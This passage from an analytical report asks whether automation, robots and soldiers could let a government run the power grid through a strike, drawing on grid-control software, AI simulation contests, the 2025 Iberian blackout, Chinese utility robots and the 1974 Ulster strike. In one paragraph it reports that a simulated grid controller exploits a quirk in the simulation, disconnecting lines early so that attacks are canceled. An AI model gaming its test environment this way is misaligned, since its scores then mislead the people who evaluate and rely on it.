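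Retirements take up much of that capacity. The IEA finds 1.7 nuclear workers and 1.4 grid workers approaching retirement for every young person who starts work in the industry, compared with 1.2 in the economy as a whole. Across all energy jobs, advanced economies have 2.4 workers nearing retirement for each one under 25, while emerging and developing economies have about one. Many authoritarian states are in the second group, so they may have younger workforces and find recruits more easily. Worldwide, two of every three people the energy industry hires between now and 2035 will replace someone who retires.

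Employers are struggling to fill jobs even without a strike. In the IEA's surveys, 46% of nuclear companies said that labor shortages had caused operational bottlenecks, and over 40% of grid companies reported high or very high competition for skilled workers. Half of the grid companies had changed their hiring requirements because of shortages. Some nuclear companies had brought in workers from other regions, which raised costs by 10% to 20%. Companies that are short of staff have an interest in describing the problem as severe, but retirement figures also suggest a shortage. A shortage also makes it easier for strikers to hold out, because they can find work elsewhere.

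Foreign crews can't always replace local ones. After storms cut off power in early 2025, several European Union countries reported trouble using crews from neighboring countries. The crews were fully trained and willing to help, but they couldn't operate the local equipment or connect to its systems. Soldiers with a few weeks of instruction would also be unfamiliar with the equipment, and they would have much less experience. Nuclear companies estimate that their employees learn 60% of their required skills on the job, and much of that knowledge is specific to one plant.

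Besides supervisors, retirees are probably the best replacements. No official count shows how many there are, how recently they last worked a shift or whether they would agree to come back.

### Who is indispensable in a given week

Suppose a regional control center has ten desks and 50 qualified operators. In a mild week, losing those 50 people would affect the region far sooner than losing its thousands of line workers. After an ice storm, the region would need the line workers just as urgently. National totals don't show these changes because they count each job the same way all year.

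These counts also group people by occupation rather than by what depends on them. Supervisory engineers are counted with other managers and engineers. A programmer who maintains a control room's SCADA system may be counted as a software worker at another company, and the only technician who understands an old substation's relays is counted as one of 20,900 repairers. The IEA puts technicians at 14.5% of the world's grid workers, or about 1.2 million people, but losing a few at a critical substation could do more damage than losing thousands elsewhere.

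The totals also include many jobs that can wait. A plant can postpone routine maintenance for a month, and a utility can stop reading meters and connecting new homes. To find the smallest group whose loyalty it needed, a government would have to go through the shift rosters and qualification records at each site. Power companies hold those records, and an authoritarian government could demand them. Strike organizers would have to work out much of the same information from what their members know.

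## How much of grid control and plant operation runs without people

Protective devices and software already make almost all the adjustments that keep a grid running from minute to minute. A program that runs every four seconds checks the balance of supply and demand 21,600 times a day, while an operator on a quiet shift might make a few dozen decisions. But the grid can collapse without those decisions, so counting actions makes it look more self-sufficient than it is.

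### From relays to control rooms

| Layer | Typical speed | What it does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | Disconnect faulty or overloaded equipment | Choose the settings and repair the fault |
| Governors | Seconds | Change a generator's output when its speed changes | Keep enough plants running with room to spare |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds, with effects over minutes | Restores frequency and agreed power exchanges | Take over when measurements fail or spare output runs out |
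| Economic dispatch | About every five minutes | Finds the cheapest output for each running plant | Check the results and override them |
| Human decisions | Minutes to hours | Switching, starting plants, emergencies, restoration | Nearly all of it, with advice from software |

A protective relay compares the current or voltage on a piece of equipment with a preset limit and opens a circuit breaker if the reading is outside it. On a high-voltage line this can take less than a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person. Many relays also reconnect a line after a lightning strike. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again and the line stays out of service until someone deals with the fault. Relays and governors respond to local measurements, so they would keep working if the control room were empty.

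Economic dispatch sets how much power each plant produces so that demand is met at the lowest cost. Suppose a city needs 300 MW. Plant A can supply up to 200 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B's power costs $40. The cheapest mix is 200 MW from A and 100 MW from B, for $8,000 an hour. If the line from plant A can carry only 150 MW, B must supply the other 150 MW and the cost rises to $9,000 an hour. Software solves this problem for hundreds of plants and thousands of lines at once, then sends the results to the plants.

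Grid and plant operations start to depend on people at timescales of about five minutes. Dispatch software can't call on a cold coal plant, because a crew has to start it and that takes hours. The software also doesn't normally decide whether a line crew may begin work or which district loses power in a shortage.

### How the software corrects an imbalance

Automatic generation control works from the area control error (ACE). Apart from small correction terms, North American control rooms calculate it like this:

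ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange means net exports. B is the bias, here in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, so the formula multiplies it by 10. B is negative by convention, so the two minus signs cancel.

For example, a region is exporting 480 MW against a schedule of 500 MW. Its bias is −50 MW per 0.1 hertz, and frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60:

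ACE = (480 − 500) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60) = −20 − 10 = −30 MW

The software therefore signals the region's plants to produce 30 MW more.

The frequency term keeps regions from counteracting each other. Suppose a plant fails in a neighboring region and frequency drops to 59.98 hertz. Governors in the first region add 10 MW, which flows to the neighbor, so exports rise to 510 MW. The ACE is then 10 − 10 = 0, and the software leaves the extra output alone. Without the frequency term, the software would treat the 10 MW as an error and cut it while the neighbor was short of power.

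All this works only while some of the running plants have spare capacity. If they can produce only 20 MW more, an ACE of −30 MW shrinks to −10 MW and stays there until someone starts another plant, buys power or cuts off customers. The calculation also needs correct measurements. When readings stop arriving or look implausible, the program typically suspends itself and an operator takes over.

### Plants with nobody on site

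Many hydroelectric plants have no permanent staff. An operator in a regional control center starts and stops the turbines and monitors the water level over a data link, and a crew visits to maintain the machinery. Companies run wind farms similarly, often monitoring hundreds of turbines from one set of screens. Each turbine automatically turns to face the wind and shuts down in a storm. Solar plants automatically start at sunrise and stop at sunset. Batteries may need the least attention from hour to hour, since their software can charge or discharge them within a fraction of a second of a change in frequency.

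Remote control moves operators to another building and reduces their number, but it doesn't eliminate them. Suppose ten dams each have one control seat, and each seat takes five people to staff. The dams then need 50 operators. If two seats in a central room replace the ten, they need only 10. A walkout by those 10 people or a broken data link would then affect every dam. The government could send people to run the dams by hand if it could find some who knew how.

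Gas plants are harder to run unattended because they burn fuel at very high temperatures and have many pumps, valves and fans that can fail. The best-known attempt to automate one is T-Point 2, a 566 MW plant in Takasago, Japan, that Mitsubishi built to test its turbines. It entered full commercial operation in July 2020. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Inside what could be the world's first autonomous power plant* (2021) said T-Point 2 would become the first autonomous combined-cycle plant. According to the article, software already predicted failures from sensor data and raised an alarm, but a person, on site or elsewhere, still had to work out the cause, decide whether the plant could keep running, schedule any downtime and arrange the spare parts. Mitsubishi aimed to automate those jobs later.

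Since then, Mitsubishi has shown only remote control. Mitsubishi Power's *Overview and Validation Status of T-Point 2 Demonstration Facility Gas Turbines*, an undated company page, describes a long-term demonstration of off-site control from a center also in Takasago. It mentions software that shortens start-up and adjusts operating settings, but it doesn't describe the plant as autonomous or give the number of people who work there. Mitsubishi may have automated more than the page describes, but a company that sells this technology would have a strong reason to advertise a large gas plant that ran without staff.

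A more recent and much larger example is in China, where the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI operating model in July 2026 at its Sichuan base, which has 10 GW of hydroelectric, wind and solar capacity. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), the system handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. Duan Tong, who runs the hydrological information office at the company's central control center, says it has cut the time for analyzing river inflow and planning operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes and raised the accuracy of inflow forecasts by around 5%.

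These figures come from a company official, as reported by a state news agency, but they are plausible because the old process consisted of tasks that suit software: collecting weather data, processing it, revising the forecast and checking the plan. But the labor saving is probably small. If planners repeated the process four times a day, cutting it from 90 minutes to 10 would save a little over five hours a day, less than one person's shift. Xinhua doesn't report any reduction in staff.

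Software can also balance a grid by adjusting demand. At the end of June 2026, China's virtual power plants, which pool car chargers and other flexible equipment, could adjust up to 20.4 GW. In a strike, they might help a government for a few hours without depending on power plant crews.

### AI grid operators in simulation

Researchers have been trying for years to automate some of the control room's harder decisions. In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE and its partners started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which ran until 2023 (*Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026). Entrants wrote programs that had to keep a simulated grid running despite changing demand and, in later years, sudden line failures. The programs could reroute power by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations, and in some contests they could also change the output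 of power plants.

The winning methods changed repeatedly, according to Zetto, Schäfer and Huang's *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). The 2019 winner used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It also left the grid alone until a line came close to its limit, a rule that all later solutions adopted. The 2022 winner searched ahead through possible moves, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The 2023 winner combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules.

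Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues worked with grid operators to build *RL2Grid* (2025), a standard set of tests for learning methods that control a power grid. Common methods did very well on a tiny grid and badly on larger ones, partly because a single substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000 possible arrangements. Human operators mostly change these arrangements based on past practice, because nobody has a workable way to calculate the best one for a large grid.

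*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) describes a controller for a new edition of the challenge that achieved a better result on a larger grid. At each five-minute step it generates possible actions, simulates their effects over the next ten minutes and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds.

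| Work | Substations in the grid | Length of each run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 | One month | Best method lasted 99% of the month on average |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 36 and 118 | One month | Best method lasted 29% of the month on average |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 | Four weeks | Lasted 98.4% of the run on average |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 | One week | Completed 189 of 208 runs |

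The scores aren't directly comparable because the runs differ in length and difficulty. Completing 189 of 208 weeks still means a collapse about once every 11 weeks, which no national grid operator would accept. But the test includes frequent attacks on power lines, so it is much harsher than ordinary operation.

The controller also exploits a quirk in the simulation. An attack in a region is canceled if one of the lines on the attacker's list is already out of service, so the controller disconnects one line per region in advance. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues turned this trick off in 764 separate practice runs, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378. But the controller completed 679 runs without the trick, compared with 706 with it, so most of its success doesn't depend on the trick.

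The controller relies on conventional optimization and simulation rather than machine learning, and the learned components the team tried brought no detectable benefit. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) likewise reports that simple decision trees copied from a learned controller completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, while the original completed 37. Operators could check a decision tree's rules before using it, which is much harder with a neural network.

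These simulations also give a rough idea of how long a grid lasts when nobody intervenes. The 14-substation grid lasted about three days on average, and the 118-substation grid got through a week in 152 of 764 runs, or 20%. The simulated power plants keep following their schedules, as if people were still starting them, fueling them and answering their alarms. That may be why the results look better than SDStaff Una's guess that most of North America would be dark within 24 hours.

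Language models have a different role, closer to that of an engineer using analysis software. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an AI agent for studying new grid connections, says such agents are still at an early stage in power system operations. Results vary a lot with the task. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), a system that corrects voltage and overload problems in simulated networks, the best model solved every test case and took under six seconds on average. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which agents had to find the 20 most dangerous of 1,035 possible double failures on a small grid but could check only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20, fewer than the 52% found by a simple script that checked the most heavily loaded lines. None of the language models tried to fix the problems, although they had a tool for doing so.

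That test dates from June 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap may have closed. During a strike, even an imperfect assistant might let a retired operator or an army engineer run an unfamiliar control desk after weeks of training instead of years. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it may be a more realistic threat to the strikers' leverage than an unstaffed control room.

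### What machines and operators did in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 Spain's operators had about two hours of warning signs, then 24 seconds in which they could do almost nothing. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol and damped the oscillations. But their measures reduced the power on some transmission lines, and voltage rises on lightly loaded lines.

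Operators can lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work, and a surplus of it raises voltage. Spanish staff switched the reactors manually. Power Magazine reports that they had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations had made voltage too low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. According to pv magazine, the operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power control they needed and what generators were providing.

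Before the grid collapsed at 12:33, Red Eléctrica had asked to reduce power flows to Portugal, but Portugal's grid operator could start the reduction only at 12:45, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). Red Eléctrica had also called for more thermal power plants, but the quickest one needed about 90 minutes to warm up.

| Time | What happened |
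|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar power disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

Automatic load shedding also cut off customers, as designed, but it couldn't stop the collapse. Load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of power. Here the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further by lightening the load on the lines. The automatic equipment did better at limiting the damage. ENTSO-E reports that once the peninsula had separated, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from a brief disruption in a small part of France.

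Red Eléctrica (2025) says that its reactors worked correctly and that some power plants failed to control voltage as the rules required. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the expert panel partly supports it. The panel also found that many generators had protection settings that didn't match the requirements or the grid's needs. People had chosen those settings long before, and nobody could correct them in 24 seconds.

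The blackout is therefore poor evidence that people handle fast emergencies better than machines. Automatic switching of the reactors might well have helped, and heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes.

People mattered much more in the restoration. Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Operators brought in power from France and Morocco and used hydroelectric plants in the Duero basin and elsewhere to start separate islands of supply, which they enlarged and joined together. By 22:00 Spain was meeting almost half its demand, according to Modern Power Systems. Software can suggest the order in which to restart a grid, but staff still had to find out which equipment was working and agree on each step with power plants and neighboring operators.

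### Legal, technical and economic reasons for keeping staff

North American grid companies can't legally leave the main control desks to software. NERC's standard PER-003, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires organizations that balance supply and demand, operate transmission lines or oversee reliability across a region to fill every real-time operating position with a certified system operator. An uncertified person may do the work only if a certified operator at the same desk directly supervises it and remains responsible for it. Companies must keep work schedules and certificates as proof, and leaving a position without a certified operator counts as a severe violation.

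The PER-003 standard doesn't set the number of positions a control room must have. A company could automate half the work done at its control room desks, merge the desks and still comply, as long as a certified person sat at each remaining one. The standard also doesn't cover power plant technicians or local distribution. Nuclear plants have separate rules, which in the United States require a licensed operator at the controls.

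To prepare for emergencies, other rules that US regulators approved (Federal Register, 2010) require every system operator to get at least 32 hours of emergency training a year, and the centers that oversee reliability to have certified staff around the clock. The rules came after an investigation of the 2003 blackout found that operating staff didn't have enough training to keep the grid reliable in an emergency.

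The technical reason for keeping people is that engineers design automation for events they expect. Spain's load shedding was designed for a shortage of power, but its grid collapsed from high voltage, the first collapse of that kind in Europe. Engineers can now automate a response to high voltage, and ENTSO-E says the solutions are already feasible, but the next large blackout may have another cause. Operators might also misread an unfamiliar event, but they can telephone a power plant, doubt a faulty sensor or try something that isn't in the instructions. Newer AI may eventually do these things too. Physical work also requires people, because software can't replace a burned-out transformer and robots do only part of the work in the field.

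Operators also cost little compared with the damage they might prevent. A control room with ten desks and 50 operators, at an assumed $150,000 per operator, would cost $7.5 million a year. Spain's blackout cut off about 25,600 MW of demand. If half of that was missing on average over 16 hours, customers went without roughly 205,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed loss of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the blackout would have cost about $1 billion, enough to pay for the control room for more than 130 years. Removing the operators would save money only if it added less than one such blackout in that time.

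Automating a power plant would also save little. At the American average of about 25 operators per gigawatt, a plant the size of T-Point 2 would have 14. If each costs $100,000 a year, automation could save at most $1.4 million a year. If the plant earns $25 per megawatt-hour after paying for fuel, it would lose that much in about four days of downtime. Remote control makes more sense at small dams and wind farms, where a permanent crew would cost a lot per unit of electricity.

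A ruler who feared a strike would weigh these reasons differently. The ruler could remove the legal requirement by decree in a day, and might accept frequent blackouts in residential districts to depend on fewer operators. But a collapse of the whole grid would also cut power to the security forces, unless they had their own generators, and the government would need skilled people to restart the grid.

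## Robots and drones in grid inspection and repair

Even if software takes over the control room, people or robots still have to go out to the lines and substations to inspect them, carry out planned maintenance, and make repairs after faults and storms. Where companies have bought robots, the robots already do much of the inspection and, under human control, some of the maintenance, but they do very little of the repair. Much of the recent evidence comes from China, whose power companies are buying robots and publicizing the results.

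| Work | What machines do in China | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Follow routes, take temperatures and pictures, flag defects | Send the machines out, check the findings, fix the defects |
| Planned maintenance | Fit and connect parts on 10-kilovolt (kV) lines | Plan the job, set up the robot and control it; do the harder jobs by hand |
| Repair after a fault or storm | Help to survey the damage | Clear, rebuild and reconnect |

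### The State Grid plan

State Grid, which runs most of China's power network, planned to buy 8,500 robots in 2026 for about 6.8 billion yuan, an average of 800,000 yuan (a little over $110,000) each. The planned purchase consisted of 5,000 four-legged robots, 3,000 two-armed inspection robots and 500 humanoids to work on lines that are carrying current. *The power grid brings in embodied AI* (Lin, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, takes these figures from an internal company plan issued in April.

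So only 6% of the planned robots are for live-line work, and most of the others would probably inspect equipment. China's 1.4 million grid workers outside construction would outnumber the robots by about 165 to 1. If each of the 8,000 other robots took over the inspection rounds of three people, they would replace 24,000 workers, less than 2% of the 1.4 million.

It isn't clear how many of the robots have arrived. In November, *Robots go to work on power sites* (Lin, 2026) still described the purchase as a plan. People in the industry told Lin that they were running small trials and that large-scale use was some years away.

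### Inspection

Inspection suits robots because the equipment stays in the same place and a wrong reading seldom damages anything. According to *Robots take up posts in Guangdong's public services* (Fu and Hang, 2026), the southern Chinese city of Dongguan has nearly 20 robot dogs in substations with no permanent staff. A worker sends a command remotely, and the dog checks the whole site by itself.

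In Hangzhou, a driverless car carries a robot dog to rooms full of distribution equipment, where the dog completes 18 checks in 20 minutes. A worker there told People's Daily that people used to take twice as long (Liu, 2026, *Hangzhou brings AI into grid operations*). Other robot dogs patrol a cable tunnel 19 meters underground, and a six-legged robot crawls through pipes 300 millimeters wide inside sealed switching equipment. A person could not do that last job without taking the equipment apart, so some of these machines add inspections instead of replacing inspectors.

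High-voltage lines hang from strings of ceramic insulators, and when one insulator fails, the others have to withstand more of the voltage. Workers used to have to climb the tower to find the failed one. In October 2026, the China Electric Power Research Institute finished a robot that tests a string of 35 insulators on a 500 kV line in six minutes, with the power on and nobody on the tower. *Diagnostic robot for transmission-line insulators completed* (Hua, 2026) reports the developer's accuracy figure of over 95%. If that means 95% of individual insulators, the robot would misjudge an average of nearly two per string (0.05 × 35 = 1.75). That is accurate enough to tell a crew where to look, but a company that replaced every insulator the robot flagged would make many unnecessary trips.

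Lin's September article reports that humanoid and four-legged robots in Guangzhou's Huangpu district recognize faults with over 90% accuracy and have replaced over 80% of repetitive manual inspection. Both figures come from China Southern Power Grid, which runs the trial, and the article doesn't explain how the company calculated them.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 parts are faulty, a robot that passed every part as healthy would be right 99% of the time and find no faults. The useful numbers would be the share of real faults the robots found and the number of false alarms they raised. The 90% could be the share of faults found, or it could be neither.

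The 80% covers only repetitive inspection rounds. If a team of 100 people spent 30% of its time on such rounds, automating 80% of the rounds would free the time of 24 people. The team would still need the other 76, plus a few of the 24 to look after the robots. Repair crews would also have more work if the robots found defects that people had missed.

Hangzhou's power company uses such machines, but at the summer peak it still sends more than 6,000 workers a day to over 1,500 sites, about four per site, according to Xinhua's *"AI employees" help Hangzhou's grid meet the summer peak* (2026). The report is promotional and its credits include thanks to the company, but a company showing off its automation has little reason to exaggerate how many people it still sends out. Many of the 6,000 may be building new lines, in which case the city could do without them for some weeks. Liu reports that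 Hangzhou's supply capacity has grown by more than 30% in five years, so the robots may be helping the company run a bigger grid without reducing its staff.

### Planned maintenance

Live-line work lets a company repair equipment without cutting off customers' power. The work is dangerous for people, who must wear thick insulating suits and keep exact distances from other wires. Robots have made the most progress on 10 kV lines, the ordinary distribution lines that run along Chinese streets and through villages.

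In July 2026, two robots in Quanzhou installed a switch on a pole, 15 meters up, while the line stayed in service. Operators on the ground controlled both robots, which worked on either side of the switch. The robots connected the leads, measured the current and removed the temporary cables that had carried power around the work. The conventional method would have cut off more than 800 households for eight hours. State Grid Quanzhou's *Two robots cooperate in the air* (2026) says the robots' fine movements are precise to 4 millimeters and lists 22 kinds of job the model can do. The company also says that using two robots was 30% more efficient than using one, but this doesn't compare them with a human crew.

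*Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026), a short Xinhua video from November, shows a similar robot working on a 10 kV line. The caption credits it with millimeter-level accuracy in tight spaces but gives no crew size. For comparison, Li (2026) reports in *Smart robot finishes a power job in 8 minutes* that two people in Beijing can assemble a lightweight model in five minutes, and that workers then pass it the wire, which it connects in eight minutes. Somebody also has to drive the truck, close off the area and watch for danger. A crew of two to four seems a reasonable guess for Luoyang. That would be about as many people as the job took before, so the robot would mostly improve safety and help keep customers connected.

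Live-line robots are in regular use. Operators in Xingan, a county in Jiangxi province, have completed 177 live-line jobs with a robot that fits grounding rings and bird deterrents, tightens clamps, connects wires and clears branches. They control the whole job remotely from the ground, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Smart robots help secure Xingan's winter power supply* (2026).

At higher voltages, crews still do difficult maintenance by hand. In October 2026 a team in Tongchuan replaced insulators on a live 330 kV line, the first job of its kind in northwestern China. One worker went up to the wire and worked at the same voltage as the line, which is safe as long as the worker stays far enough from anything at a different voltage. Another worked from the tower, and a third only monitored the distances. Xiao (2026), in *A first for the northwest*, reports that the team surveyed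 the site with a drone and used a powered lift instead of a rope ladder, which raised efficiency by over 40%. But the company still needed the same specialists as before, and probably has few of them.

Power plants are trying humanoids on simpler tasks. In the summer of 2026, a gas plant in Neijiang, Sichuan province, began training two of them to switch 6 kV equipment on and off, a job that can badly burn a worker if it goes wrong. The plant expected the robots to start work in November, according to *A Sichuan company's first humanoid "employees" begin a trial* (Liu and Liu, 2026). In August the team was still testing whether the robots could walk between the cabinets without bumping into them.

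Nearly all these accounts come from the utilities, the developers or state media. They are decent evidence that a robot did a certain job on a certain line, since a company's own crews and customers could contradict a false claim. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because no one publishes the jobs that a robot abandoned and a person finished. Xingan's figure of 177 jobs would be more useful alongside the number of attempts and the number of live-line jobs that people did over the same period. None of the reports gives a utility's staff numbers before and after it bought robots, the figure that would matter most in a strike.

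### Why repair is harder

A robot that installs a switch on an undamaged pole can start from a detailed 3D model of the site. After a storm, the pole may be leaning, with a tree across the wires and floodwater around the base. The crew has to work out what happened, decide what might fall next and choose an order of work that won't make things worse. Few of these sites are alike, so engineers can't program the whole job in advance, and nobody has large amounts of data from robots doing this kind of repair.

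Robots also have difficulty with touch. A loose clamp heats up and can fail, but overtightening it can damage the wire. A person feels the bolt tighten and adjusts, even as the wire swings. A robot needs sensors and software that do the same within a fraction of a second. If its arm slips toward another live part, it can cause a short circuit. According to Lin's September article, robots cannot yet handle live-line operations, complex maintenance or sudden faults, partly because one wrong movement can destroy equipment or injure someone.

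Long tasks multiply small errors. If a job has n steps and a robot completes each one with probability p, then

chance of finishing without help = pⁿ

If a robot has a 98% chance of completing each step of a ten-step job, it finishes the job 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 99% of the time. A company could accept an 82% success rate for taking photographs, but not for switching off a high-voltage circuit.

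In November 2026, China Southern Power Grid ran a contest that tested robots on three real tasks: inspecting a substation, cutting power in an emergency, and checking for voltage before replacing a meter. Lin (2026) reports in *Robots step onto the front line* that 15 of 93 teams got through an online simulation to the practical round. Several teams said the site was much harder than their laboratories, which had ideal floors and equipment positions. Many failed at the cabinet doors, according to Lin's later November article. Liang Shouyu, an AI expert at the company, blamed weak decision-making over long tasks and said that many robot demonstrations follow preprogrammed movements. This account is better evidence than the success stories because the company wants robots to succeed and still described their failures. The robots may improve quickly, though, and opening cabinet doors seems unlikely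 to remain a problem for decades.

Human operators can help a robot that gets stuck, but Liang argues that they couldn't help thousands at once. In a blackout, they might not be able to help any. The Quanzhou robots, for example, send their data over a 5G mobile network, and phone towers stop working when their backup batteries run out. A repair robot would need its own radio link or an operator nearby.

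Access and safety also take up much of a crew's time. Somebody has to clear the road and bring a truck close enough to lift a new pole. Before anyone touches a wire, the crew has to make sure it is dead and will stay dead, because a wrongly connected household generator can send current back into it. After a storm in Hawaii in August 2026, the utility brought in crews from California and expected to restore power to almost everyone on the island of Hawaii within days, except in some remote and badly damaged areas, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiian Electric crews joined by partner California utility workers* (2026).

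### Crews after a storm or an air raid

Hurricane Isaias hit the southeastern United States on Friday, October 9, 2026. About 950,000 customers were without power at the peak. By Monday morning, the number had fallen 83% to 160,000 (Walton, 2026, *160K customers without power in Southeastern US*).

That speed required many people. Before the hurricane arrived, Alabama Power, one of several utilities in its path, mobilized 5,700 extra personnel from 25 states (Scofield, 2026, *When the storm comes, our lineworkers drive toward it*). Missouri's electric cooperatives sent another 184 line workers to Alabama (Shiner, 2026, *Boone Electric sends 10 lineworkers to Alabama*). Scofield heads an energy industry group and wrote the article to praise the crews, but the 5,700 figure is specific and fits how American utilities normally prepare for hurricanes.

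The 5,700 workers equal about 4.5% of all American line workers, although some probably cut trees or assessed damage. Scofield describes 16-hour shifts, often for weeks. If all 5,700 worked such a shift every day, they would work about 91,000 hours a day, as much as 16,000 people working 40-hour weeks. During a strike, outside crews like these might refuse to come.

Utilities can reduce how much repair their lines need. Walton reports that utilities credited grid modernization with keeping more customers connected during Isaias, and that Florida Power & Light said its underground lines performed eight times better than its overhead ones. A government could bury the lines to its bases and data centers and need line crews less often, even without repair robots. But burying lines is expensive per kilometer, and underground faults take longer to find and dig up.

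Ukraine's repair crews have been patching the country's grid since October 2022, when Russia began its large missile and drone attacks on it. New attacks sometimes hit sites they have already fixed. Crews often have to wait for an air-raid alert to end before starting work, and second strikes on the same place have killed workers. Few employers have a stronger reason to send robots instead, yet people still do the repairs. They can reroute power and rebuild lines quickly, but a wrecked transformer can delay them for much longer. Their work shows that a grid can survive repeated damage if it has enough willing crews. But they are defending their own country, so it would be a mistake to expect the same effort from crews working for a government they hate.

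Such a government wouldn't need to repair everything. According to Scofield, American crews first make damaged areas safe and fix the transmission lines and substations that feed whole regions, then restore hospitals, water systems and emergency call centers, and reach individual houses last. A ruler could put police bases and data centers first. Suppose a storm breaks the network in 2,000 places, and only 20 of the breaks are on the lines from power plants to the security forces' sites. If each repair takes a crew of five a day, 20 loyal crews, or 100 people, could reconnect those sites in a day. They would need 100 days to repair the whole network. Line workers could leave cities dark for months and still fail to cut off the machines, unless nearly all of them joined the strike or new damage kept occurring.

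## The failed plan to replace power workers with troops in Northern Ireland, 1974

A government without enough loyal power workers may turn to its soldiers. The British government prepared to do so in Northern Ireland in May 1974, when a strike by Protestant workers cut the province's electricity supply by more than half. It had troops available at two days' notice but never sent them into a power station. The Department of Commerce, which was in charge of the province's electricity and oil, gave the fullest account of why in *May 1974 UWC Strike*, an internal review it wrote that July.

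### Sunningdale and the strikers

Unionists, who are mostly Protestant and want to stay in the United Kingdom, had governed Northern Ireland alone for 50 years when London abolished their parliament in March 1972. In December 1973, at Sunningdale in England, the British and Irish governments and the parties forming a new power-sharing government agreed to create a Council of Ireland linking the province with the Republic. Many unionists saw the council as a step toward unification. The new government, called the Executive, took office in January 1974 and included nationalists, who are mostly Catholic and want a united Ireland. In the general election that February, opponents of the Sunningdale agreement won 51% of the province's votes and 11 of its 12 seats in the British Parliament, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

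The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) was a small committee of loyalists, or militant unionists, backed by Protestant paramilitary groups. One member, Billy Kelly, worked in the power industry and had recruited supporters in the generating stations. British miners had recently cut electricity supplies enough to force industry onto a three-day week, and the UWC hoped to do something similar. On 14 May the province's Assembly voted down a motion against the Sunningdale agreement, and the UWC called a general strike for the next day.

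Most people went to work anyway. But the power cuts began at 7 a.m., and by lunchtime several large factories had closed for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News. Paramilitaries blocked roads and threatened people trying to get to work.

The power workers planned to cut output from about 725 MW to 400 MW (Anderson, *Fourteen May Days*, 1994). Their political allies said that homes, farms and hospitals used about two-thirds of the electricity, and that any hardship would therefore be the government's fault for not cutting off industry. But two-thirds of 725 MW is about 483 MW, so 400 MW was too little even on the strikers' own figures. The Northern Ireland Electricity Service, which ran the grid, also could not direct supplies to homes and farms first. Farms were so scattered that guaranteeing them power at certain hours would have meant switching on the whole distribution system.

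### The emergency plan and the engineers' declaration

The Northern Ireland Electricity Service had an emergency plan for a strike by manual workers. Soldiers would take the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs in the power stations, and the supervisory engineers would stay and direct them. The plan gave the army seven days to get ready, but early in the strike the army had the necessary troops available at 48 hours' notice. Aveyard (2015), in *'We couldn't do a Prague'*, rejects another historian's claim that the defense secretary had refused to shorten the notice for technicians based in England, and attributes the delay to the difficulty of assembling the right people.

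Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, asked on 17 May whether a nuclear submarine could power Belfast. Officials replied that one could leave within 48 hours but that its electricity wasn't compatible with the grid, according to files described in Melaugh's *New Year Releases 2005*.

Once people began to publicly discuss using troops, supervisory engineers at the Belfast and Ballylumford stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if soldiers moved in. The plan now had nobody to direct the soldiers, and sending them in would drive out the engineers who were keeping the remaining supply going. The UWC made a similar threat on 19 May. It said its members would keep a station running for essential services, but only if the government didn't call in troops, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Workers back down on Ulster stoppage*.

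Melaugh notes in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* that members of the Executive had learned the day before that the army couldn't run the stations on its own. The Belfast stations later closed, and the province came to depend mainly on Ballylumford.

### Two weeks on less than half the power

By 20 May supply had settled at about 40% of normal for the time of year, or about 290 MW if normal was 725 MW. A planning paper held by the province's public record office (PRONI, 1977) puts the minimum for completely safe operation at 350 to 450 MW. The equipment had changed somewhat by 1977, but during the strike the grid was probably running with little protection against a collapse. NIES rotated the power cuts, and outside Belfast people spent more time without electricity than with it. The rotation depended on technical staff who volunteered to work long hours and operated switches by hand across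 the province, sometimes in dangerous areas.

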